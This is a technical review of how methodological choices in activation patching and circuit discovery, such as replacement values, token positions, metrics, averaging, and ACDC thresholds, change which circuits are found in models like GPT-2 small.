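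The term "path patching" often refers to something narrower than patching a whole path. Barez and colleagues define it as replacing the activation along a single edge. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term, replaced one head's influence on another head or on the logits, letting that influence pass through MLP blocks but not through other heads. One connection in their IOI circuit can therefore include several MLP blocks.

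Patching single connections can distinguish mechanisms that look the same under node ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two ways components A and B might affect an output. A might work entirely through B, or A might affect the output directly while B receives A's output and boosts or cancels its signal. Replacing only what A sends directly to the output distinguishes these cases.

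Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used paths to refine an explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. After a text has mentioned "Nathan", these heads help the model continue a later "N" with "athan". They first hypothesized that an induction head's query depends only on the current token, which reaches the head directly. This explained 48.7% of the heads' effect, on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming the heads don't matter and 100% means the same loss as the original model on every example. Adding the paths through which first-layer heads pass on the current token raised the figure to 72.6%.

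A circuit made of whole heads can't represent this refined claim, because it must either leave out the first-layer heads or include them with everything they carry from earlier tokens. Even with similar changes for keys and values, the combined hypothesis explained only 48.6%, up from 28.2%.

### Token positions

A transformer runs every component at every token position, so an analyst can treat a head as one node or as a separate node at each position. The 2022 IOI circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads (18%). Wang and colleagues also specify the position at which each head matters, and the circuit includes only 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

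Automated searches usually add up an edge's importance over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two problems with this. Suppose an edge scores +100 at one position and −95 at another. Its total is 5, so the search may drop it even though it matters a great deal at both. Adding up scores can also overrate an edge with small effects at many positions. An edge that scores 5 at each of 20 positions totals 100, which ranks it above an edge that scores 60 at one position and 0 elsewhere.

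To measure the cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges for IOI twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once adding up absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. As a control, they compared rankings made by one method on different samples of prompts, which differed by 3.9%. For the other problem, they compared adding up an edge's scores with taking its highest score at any position, and the top 1% differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% in the control.

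The position-aware method scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges for the information that attention heads move between positions, so the graph of GPT-2 small grows to about 593,000 edges for an average IOI prompt. On the task of completing a date range with a later year, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Some of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit has to keep each of its edges at every position, but it still means that the model could do without most of those copies.

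Positions are harder to compare when prompts vary in length. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They call this division a schema, and the analyst has to choose it too. For the date task, one schema written by a language model put all four digits of the starting year into a single span, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. Small circuits were less faithful with the single span. When the language model was given the tokens that most influenced GPT-2 small's answer, it split the year as the humans had.

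### Noising and denoising

Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run. If the right answer disappears, the clean activations they replaced were necessary for it when the rest of the run was clean. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run. If the right answer returns, those clean activations were sufficient to restore it. Zero and mean ablation resemble noising because they also test what breaks a clean run.

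Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two directions can find different components. Suppose component C receives inputs from A and B. Both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the behaviour appears when C is 1. Patching one input at a time gives:

| Gate | Direction | C before patching | C after patching A | C after patching B | Inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
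| A AND B | Noising | 1 | 0 | 0 | A and B |
| A AND B | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| A OR B | Noising | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| A OR B | Denoising | 0 | 1 | 1 | A and B |

Noising just one input of an OR gate, A or B, changes nothing because the other input is still 1. Denoising just one input of an AND gate changes nothing because the other is still 0. These results are correct, since neither input of an OR gate is necessary and neither input of an AND gate is sufficient, but it would be wrong to conclude that A and B play no part. Patching both at once would reveal their role, but GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of heads and MLP blocks, and many more groups of three or more.

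The backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit behave roughly like the spare input of an OR gate, but real backups are usually imperfect. In a case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so noising the original component still revealed the other 30%.

AND gates occur when a component needs several pieces of information. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. A successful denoising experiment may therefore find a cross-section of the circuit and miss everything before it.

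*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the largest estimated effects of denoising were in layers 17–22 of the residual stream, while those of noising were in layers 26–35. The paper interprets this to mean that the model builds the relevant information in the middle layers and is most vulnerable to disruption in the late ones. An analyst who had patched in only one direction would have picked out different layers depending on the direction.

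### Inputs that depend on each other

Many searches check edges one by one and leave an edge corrupted if corrupting it made little difference. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show how this affects an OR gate whose inputs, A and B, are both 1. Corrupting A changes nothing, so the search drops A. Corrupting B then makes both inputs 0 and breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps B. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Two analysts can therefore get different circuits from the same model, prompts, replacement values and threshold if they check the edges in a different order.

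If A is 1 and B is 0 on a new prompt, the model still gives the right answer through the same OR gate, but the two analysts would disagree about whether it was using the circuit. They could disagree in the same way about IOI if one used the 26-head version of the circuit and the other used the 13-head version.

Chen and colleagues propose searching in both directions. They classify edges that only noising finds as parts of AND gates, edges that only denoising finds as parts of OR gates, and edges that both find as inputs that add together. This classification works only if both searches return about the same number of edges. Otherwise, the larger circuit will contain extra edges that look like parts of gates.

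They tested this on GPT-2 small with IOI and two other tasks. Removing a circuit found in both directions damaged the model more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. With one search method and 1,000-edge IOI circuits, the noising circuits from different random seeds differed by about 90 more edges than the combined circuits did. In the IOI circuit, the inputs to OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

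The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show theirs are better. But faithfulness is the wrong measure for this purpose, because a circuit needs only one input of an OR gate to reproduce the behaviour.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measure directly whether two components depend on each other. Applied to noising, their test combines four runs:

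T = (output with both noised) − (output with A noised) − (output with B noised) + (output with neither noised)

With the 0/1 inputs above, T is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 for the AND gate and 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for the OR gate. If C simply adds A and B, T is 0 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 0. A's effect is then the same whatever happens to B, so an analyst can safely reuse measurements made on one component at a time.

They also calculate how much one-at-a-time patching leaves undetermined when one component affects the next linearly. With two components, a cubic polynomial for the output has 10 coefficients, and patching the components separately can determine only 7 independent combinations of those coefficients. With five components, there are 56 coefficients, and separate patching can determine only 16 independent combinations.

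Kadu and colleagues applied the test to S-inhibition heads and name mover heads in GPT-2 small. When they changed an S-inhibition head, the name mover's usual effect shifted by a median of 2.62% across runs, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. These results give some support for adding up the heads' direct contributions. But the experiment fixed the name mover's output, so it didn't test the S-inhibition heads' main role in the 2022 circuit, which is to change what the name movers write.

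### Three published circuits under other tests

Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI circuit while changing one part of the procedure at a time. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of edges at particular token positions, but tested it by mean-ablating the nodes outside it at those positions, which gave the figure of 87%. The alternatives gave different scores:

| Change to the test | Effect on measured faithfulness |
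|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% at specific positions |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
| Ablate outside components at every position, with no exceptions for position | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the mean | Higher |

The third change was to ignore positions. The circuit normally includes a head only at the positions where it is supposed to matter. Miller and colleagues instead kept the circuit's heads or edges at every position in the prompt and ablated the rest at every position. This left more of the model intact, but the circuit scored lower, so some of what was added seems to have worked against the right answer.

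The higher scores with edge ablation may have a similar explanation. Removing one edge disturbs less than removing one node, but testing a whole circuit by its edges removes more than testing it by its nodes. In the two-layer network, a node test of a circuit containing f₀ and f₁ leaves all four paths intact. If the circuit lists only the edges of the path through both layers, an edge test corrupts the other three paths. For IOI, the unlisted edges between the circuit's heads may have reduced the preference for "Mary", which would explain why removing them raised the score above 100%.

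A circuit that scores above 100% is not reproducing the model's behaviour, so a higher score isn't better here. Miller and colleagues find the result concerning because edge ablation at specific positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. Even under one method, scores varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The order of averaging also changed the overall score.

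These experiments kept the circuit fixed, so they don't directly show changes in which components it includes. But researchers use such scores to decide when a circuit is finished. Miller and colleagues suggest that other scores might have led Wang and colleagues to include different edges.

Scores for the circuit that completes Python documentation also depended on how it was tested. The original researchers had specified edges and positions but tested whole nodes at all positions, using resampling. When Miller and colleagues tested the circuit's edges, mean ablation gave much higher scores than resampling, so the choice of method might have changed how much the original researchers trusted their circuit. Restricting the circuit to its specified positions also gave low scores, which suggests that the model performs important computation at other positions in the prompt.

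For the circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays, Miller and colleagues tested edges at specific positions and changed only the replacement value. Accuracy was much lower under resampling, at 0%. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33%, the accuracy expected from guessing among the three sports. Resampling scored worse because of spoofing, since the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have found the full circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

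### Splitting a node can make it look necessary

Wang and colleagues also wanted circuits to be minimal, with no irrelevant nodes. A node passes their test if removing it makes a large difference to the circuit, possibly after some other nodes have been removed. On the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván show that dividing the model more finely can, surprisingly, expose fewer parts that the circuit can do without.

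In their example, node A performs the task perfectly. Another node, O, always outputs 0, so removing it makes no difference and the circuit {A, O} is not minimal. Now suppose O consists of two parts, one that always outputs −1 and one that always outputs +1. Replacing either part with zero leaves the other uncancelled and makes the answer wrong. The finer circuit {A, −1, +1} therefore passes the test for minimality, although A alone would perform the task equally well.

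Switching from nodes to edges can have the same effect. In the two-layer network, suppose f₁ subtracts whatever it receives from f₀. Zeroing f₀'s output removes both its direct contribution and the subtraction, so the final output doesn't change and f₀ looks irrelevant. Zeroing only the edge from f₀ to f₁ stops the subtraction but leaves f₀'s direct contribution, so the final output changes and the edge looks essential.

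Niels and Iván recommend testing the removal of every subset of nodes. This would catch the cancelling pair, but the number of subsets doubles with each extra node, so the test is practical only for small circuits or for groups of nodes that the analyst already suspects.

### Which choices have a right answer

Some of these choices follow from what the analyst claims. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit defined by edges needs edge ablation, because ablating nodes leaves intact connections that are not in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that a looser test of this kind inflated the accuracy of their circuits, the opposite of what happened with IOI. Likewise, a circuit that specifies token positions needs a test that distinguishes between them. By these standards, the test that gave 87% for IOI handled positions correctly but not edges.

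The direction is also fairly clear when the claim is that a circuit produces the behaviour by itself. The stronger test is to run the clean prompt and noise everything outside the circuit, so that information about the prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. Restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run is weaker because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the restored information can travel along edges outside the circuit.

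There is no comparable rule for how finely to divide the model or whether a circuit should specify positions. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large components and moving to smaller ones, with path patching last, but their advice is about saving effort. There is also no rule for whether the spare input of an OR gate belongs in the circuit. An analyst can leave it out to find the smallest set of components that gives the right answer, but needs to keep it to predict what the model will do when the other input fails.

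## Choosing the metric

Ablating a component can change the model's logit for every token in its vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens. An analyst has to reduce these changes to a single number, the metric, before comparing it with a threshold. Two analysts who run the same ablation on the same prompts can therefore find different circuits if they use different metrics.

### Five common metrics

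The logit difference uses the logits directly. Answer probability and KL divergence first convert them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Answer probability is P for the right answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer has the highest logit, either among all tokens or among a short list of candidates. KL divergence compares the full model's probabilities P with the ablated model's probabilities Q:

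KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) × ln(P(i) ÷ Q(i))

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Percentage recovered rescales one of the other metrics so that the full model scores 100%. The 87% for the 2022 IOI circuit is one logit difference divided by another, so 0% would mean no preference between the names. Zhang and Nanda instead put 0% at the corrupted run's score:

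percentage recovered = (score − baseline) ÷ (full model's score − baseline) × 100%

If the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3, the circuit recovers 75% of the model's score. Measured from a baseline of −4, the same circuit recovers 87.5%, so percentages from two papers may not be comparable. If a circuit scores below the baseline, the percentage is negative. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit research, reports these negative values instead of rounding them up to zero, because the sign is informative.

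| Metric | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | All other tokens, and any change that affects both names equally |
| Answer probability | Which tokens share the remaining probability, and most changes when the probability is already near 0 or 1 |
| Top-1 accuracy | How close the decision was |
| KL divergence | Which answer is right, and whether the change helped or hurt |
| Percentage recovered | Whatever the underlying metric leaves out, and the absolute size of the scores |

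### One head, four verdicts

Suppose only three tokens matter: the right name, the wrong name and some other word. An analyst ablates one attention head and records the logits before and after.

| | Full model | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of right name | 10 | 7 |
| Logit of wrong name | 7 | 4 |
| Logit of other word | 6 | 6 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 |
| Top answer | Right name | Right name |
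| Probability of right name | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| KL divergence from full model | 0 | 0.23 nats |

With a cut-off of 0.1 on each metric, the head counts as part of the circuit by probability and KL divergence but not by logit difference or accuracy. Lowering the cut-off wouldn't settle the disagreement, because logit difference and accuracy don't change at all. Percentage recovered is 100% if the analyst computes it from the logit difference.

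The head adds 3 to the logits of both names. Zhang and Nanda argue that such a head should not count as part of the IOI circuit, however important it is, and they recommend the logit difference partly because it excludes these heads. An analyst asking why the model outputs a name at all would want to include the head. The choice of metric therefore partly determines which task is being studied, as does the choice of replacement value.

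KL divergence is the natural choice if the circuit should reproduce the model's full output distribution on these prompts. But it also counts changes that have nothing to do with names, such as a shift in probability from "the" to "a". It is also asymmetric, so exchanging P and Q in the example gives 0.50 nats instead of 0.23.

KL divergence can also cause numerical problems. A computer may round a very small probability to zero, which can make the divergence infinite. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this for Pythia-160M and uses logit and probability differences instead, although its experiments with KL led to similar conclusions. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) finds that rounding errors distort edge scores below about 0.000001. The largest edges keep roughly the same ranking, but some small edges end up on the wrong side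 of a threshold. The problem is worse in GPT-2 medium than in smaller models because its edges have smaller scores.

### Components that lower the right answer's score

The 2022 IOI circuit includes two negative name mover heads, which reduce the correct name's logit. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" by token replacement, logit difference and KL divergence both detected the two heads, but probability missed one of them, head 10 in layer 11.

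The reason is that a probability can't fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Zhang and Nanda's detection rule required a drop of at least 0.027, which would have taken the probability almost to zero, and restoring this head lowered it by 0.022. With noise as the corruption, the right name had a probability of 0.13, which left more room for a drop, and the probability metric detected both heads.

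They then replaced all three names with unrelated ones, which cut the correct name's probability to 0.0005. Both negative heads were now undetectable using probability but still detectable using logit difference. An analyst who uses probability can therefore miss more of the circuit when the corruption is stronger.

The metric also affected where factual recall seemed to happen in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues had located it at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at each position and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the last subject token had a larger effect than the middle ones only when measured by probability.

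Leaving out harmful components can also make an incomplete circuit appear complete. Suppose a model's helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and its harmful heads subtract 2, for a total of 4. A circuit with two-thirds of the helpful effect and no harmful heads also has a logit difference of 4, so it scores 100% despite missing parts of both kinds. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence helps because it penalises deviations in either direction, but it also includes the irrelevant variation.

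### Sharp and discrete metrics

Components add to the residual stream, so their direct effects on the logits roughly add up, but their effects on probabilities don't. With two possible answers, adding 2 to the right answer's logit raises its probability from 27% to 73% if that logit started 1 below the other, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it started 4 above. The same contribution can therefore look large or negligible depending on what the other components have contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda call metrics like probability overly sharp, because they exaggerate effects near a threshold and shrink them elsewhere.

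Accuracy is worse than logit difference at showing how much each head contributes. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the logit difference, and without them the correct name's logit would be 3 below the wrong name's. With all three, it is 3 above. Removing any one head leaves it 1 above, so accuracy doesn't change and none of the heads seems to matter. If the analyst instead starts with all three removed and restores them one at a time, accuracy changes only when the second is restored, so only that head seems to matter. The logit difference changes by 2 for each head in both experiments.

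Heimersheim and Nanda give a real example from GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The answer's rank jumped near layer 15 and showed no other change. Its probability jumped near layer 17 and was flat soon afterwards, though the logit difference rose only modestly at that layer. A reader of either the rank or the probability plot might conclude that one layer was mostly responsible for the answer.

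They advise computing several metrics, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. When metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, likewise argue that the logit difference reflects the success of a patch better than the share of answers that flip.

The logit difference can still be misleading, because it also rises when the wrong answer's logit falls. Suppose the difference is +6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run, where the right name has a logit of 4 and the wrong name 10. A patch that breaks the model and makes all its logits equal brings the difference to 0, which counts as 50% recovery even though the right name's probability is then about 1 in 50,000. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

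They consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finished circuit, since people often care about getting the right answer. They also expect the choice of metric to matter less at that stage, because all metrics should agree on whether the circuit is right. Tests of published circuits suggest that this expectation is too optimistic.

### The order of averaging

After choosing a metric, an analyst still has to combine its scores across prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2.

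| | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | |

Dividing the averages gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100%, while averaging the ratios gives 137.5%. The circuit is off by 1 on both prompts, but the first calculation doesn't show this because the errors cancel.

Wang and colleagues got their 87% for IOI by dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. Miller and colleagues found that computing the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 20,000%. Dividing the averages avoids such extremes, but a circuit can then score well even if it is too weak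 on some prompts and too strong on others. Miller and colleagues found one such pattern in the IOI circuit, which consistently scored higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) still defines full faithfulness as recovering the model's mean outcome, and the circuit in the example recovers it perfectly. It separately scores the damage from removing the circuit, because a circuit can support the behaviour without the full model depending on it.

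### Scores on single prompts

Averaging the size of each prompt's error, without its sign, would stop errors from cancelling, but a rare large error could still disappear in the average. To look for such errors, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, measured the KL divergence between model and circuit on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for each of three published circuits. When the pairs matched in the way the original datasets did, the results in nats were:

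| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the full model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gives that answer a probability of 55%, and 8.83 would mean about 0.015%. For IOI, the paper lists ten of the worst matched pairs. In all ten, the full model put the right name first and the circuit put the repeated name first.

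The prompts on which the IOI circuit does worst look ordinary. Many involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit, but this is only a guess. The dataset has just eight objects, and when they paired clean and corrupted prompts at random, the clean prompt mentioned a basketball in four of the ten worst pairs.

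Random pairing raised the mean for IOI from 0.59 to 5.15, because the corrupted prompt could differ in object and place as well as names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend random pairing as a fair test, since the published explanation of IOI doesn't depend on objects or places. But the replacement also deletes more information, so part of the increase may reflect a change in the task.

The later-year circuit did much better. Its top answer matched the model's even on the ten random pairs with the highest KL divergence, which reached 5.31 nats. Most of these pairs used years such as 1694, which leave few valid completions. A high KL divergence therefore doesn't always mean a wrong answer, so accuracy is a useful second check.

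Samples can bound a percentile, but even a million can't establish the true worst case. By the paper's calculation, 1,282 independent samples are enough to be 95% confident that the 96th percentile of the sample is no lower than the true 95th percentile. Behaviour on the remaining 5% of prompts could still be arbitrarily bad.

### Statistical tests

A score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

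- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed a margin of 10 percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores should bear no relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should do more damage than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

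Two compiled models passed all three tests. The tests were also applied to four circuits from trained models, including an induction circuit from a two-layer model.

| Circuit | Prompts where circuit outscores model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 24% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Later year | 7% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
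| Induction | 3% | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The entry for Python documentation is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix report different results. The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is weak evidence because the dataset had only 40 sequences and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often the test misses a real dependence.

The equivalence test catches some differences that an average hides, but it misses others because it counts wins without regard to their size. A circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails. The circuit with scores of 3 and 2 against the model's 4 and 1 wins once and loses once, so it would pass on a larger dataset with the same pattern, even though its score differs from the model's on every prompt.

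The published circuits do much better when compared with random ones. The IOI and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. By this standard, they capture something real about the task. They also seem to contain many edges that aren't needed for faithfulness, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the later-year circuit's with little effect on it.

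### Circuits and the model's errors

All these tests pool the prompts that the model gets right with those it gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two groups and counts how often the circuit chooses the same answer as the full model in each. When the full model is wrong, the circuit succeeds only if it gives the same wrong answer, so a correct answer counts as a failure.

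GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 prompts that the model got right. Besides the 2022 circuit and one from ACDC, they used two other automated methods: EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges it can switch off. Under mean ablation, the results were:

| Circuit | Size | Logit difference recovered | Agreement when model is right | Agreement when model is wrong |
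|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 circuit | 26 heads | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 116.7% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 98.7% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 edges | 148.6% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two candidate names, choosing at random would reproduce half of GPT-2 small's errors. These circuits reproduce fewer because they usually give the right name where the model gives the wrong one. This can't be seen from overall agreement, because always giving the right name would match the model on 99.1% of prompts and still reproduce none of its errors.

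The three automated methods all tried to match the full model's output distribution, including its errors, so their poor results don't come from targeting the right answer. Errors were rare in the data used to find the circuits, which may explain part of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. A gap also remained where errors were common. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 got 38.4% of the training questions wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

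The gap might also arise because models make errors mostly on close calls, which any small disturbance could flip. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by a similar margin. For Llama-3.1 on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on only 46.7% of these close correct answers, compared with 54.9% of errors, so close calls could explain the gap there. They can't explain it for the 2022 IOI circuit, which agreed with the model on 94.9% of close correct answers and 14.8% of errors.

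The pattern isn't universal. For Python documentation, an EAP-IG circuit under mean ablation reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers. A small gap between these rates can also be a bad sign. Resampling narrowed the gap for the hand-built circuit on this task mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for components missing from the 2022 IOI circuit. Their search rewarded agreement on errors and penalised extra components and lost agreement on correct answers. It added 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of similar structure raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%. Because a circuit can reproduce errors in a two-answer task just by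 being wrong more often, another control biased the original circuit towards the repeated name until agreement on correct answers fell by the same amount. This raised agreement on errors to only 20.4%.

Many of the additions seem to carry information about the object. In one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues examined 137 model errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced. They replaced the information the circuit drew from the object, such as "bone", with information from "snack", which corrected the name in 107 cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so the object apparently affects the answer partly through heads that were already in the circuit. The published explanation of IOI gives the object no role, an omission also suggested by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's worst prompts. The two sets of cases may have different causes,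 though, because on those prompts the circuit was wrong where the model was right.

An analyst who scores circuits by average logit difference has little reason to include any of the 63 additions, and leaving them out may be reasonable if the aim is to explain how GPT-2 small gets IOI right. But the model gives the wrong name on all 225 of those prompts, and someone who used the 26-head circuit to predict the model's answers would expect the right name on 193 of them.

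## Choosing the pruning threshold and search procedure

After choosing a metric, the analyst has to decide how much damage removing an edge must cause for the edge to count as part of the circuit. The analyst also needs a search procedure, because even GPT-2 small has too many subsets of edges to test them all. The damage from removing an edge depends on which other edges are already gone, so two procedures with the same threshold can find different circuits.

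### How ACDC searches

ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
2. At the current node, take one incoming edge and replace its activation with the value from the corrupted prompt. Any edge already dropped stays corrupted.
3. Measure how far the output now is from the full model's output. If this step increased the distance by less than a threshold τ (tau), drop the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
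4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

With KL divergence as the metric, G as the full model and H as the current subgraph, ACDC drops an edge e if

KL(G ‖ H without e) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. In the Python documentation task, ACDC dropped 1,343 of 1,377 edges at τ = 0.095, so under this rule alone the divergence could have reached about 128, but the finished circuit's was 1.2. ACDC also drops any edge whose removal brings the output closer to the full model's, because the increase is then negative.

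### An example with three edges

Suppose edges A and B can each compensate for the other's removal. Removing either one alone worsens the metric by 0.01, and then removing the other worsens it by a further 0.49. Removing a third edge, C, worsens it by 0.03 whether or not A and B are present.

At τ = 0.02, an analyst who visits A first drops it, because 0.01 is below the threshold. Removing B would now cost 0.49, so B stays, and C stays because 0.03 is above the threshold. The circuit is {B, C}. If the analyst visits B first, the circuit is {A, C}. Other thresholds give other circuits:

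| τ | A visited before B | B visited before A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} |
| 0.02 | {B, C} | {A, C} |
| 0.05 | {B} | {A} |

The two circuits at τ = 0.02 have a Jaccard index of 0.33, and the two at τ = 0.05 share no edges. All four are fairly faithful. The total damage is 0.01 for either two-edge circuit and 0.04 for either one-edge circuit, compared with 0.50 if both A and B are missing.

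Lowering the threshold can swap edges in the circuit as well as add them. Suppose removing A alone worsens the metric by 0.02 instead of 0.01, and the analyst always visits A first. At τ = 0.025, ACDC drops A and keeps B. At τ = 0.015, it keeps A and then drops B, because removing B worsens the metric by only 0.01 while A is still there.

Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with this kind of backup, in which two heads feed an OR gate, and ACDC found only one of the heads. The order in which ACDC visits heads also affected their results for induction in a real two-layer model. They got better results by visiting each layer's heads in increasing order of index, though nothing about induction makes that the right order.

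### What changed when Conmy and colleagues varied the settings

For the Python documentation task, Conmy and colleagues compared several ACDC circuits with the edges that the original researchers had proposed by hand.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from full model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
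| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Edges proposed by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely resembles the hand-built one, but both score wrong answers above correct ones, and reproducing the model's behavior requires a larger circuit. Attention head 2 in layer 1, which the original researchers considered helpful but not essential, is absent from the 34-edge circuit but present in the 258-edge and 98-edge ones.

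A value of τ is also hard to interpret without knowing the other settings. When Conmy and colleagues kept logit difference as the metric and τ at 0.067 but replaced activations with zeros, the circuit grew from 98 edges to 177 and its KL divergence rose from 0.67 to 3.35.

On the IOI task, ACDC at τ = 0.0575 found nine heads, all from the 2022 circuit, but no negative name movers. At τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 edges and found negative name movers, along with many heads that the 2022 study had not documented. There may be no threshold that includes the negative heads and excludes the undocumented ones. It's unclear whether the undocumented heads are errors, since the 2022 circuit may be incomplete.

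To compare metrics without choosing a single τ, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds and plotted the share of the reference circuit's edges it found against the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing. When they switched from KL divergence to the task's own metric, the area fell from 0.87 to 0.59 for IOI and from 0.85 to 0.46 for the later-year task, but only from 0.98 to 0.97 for Python documentation.

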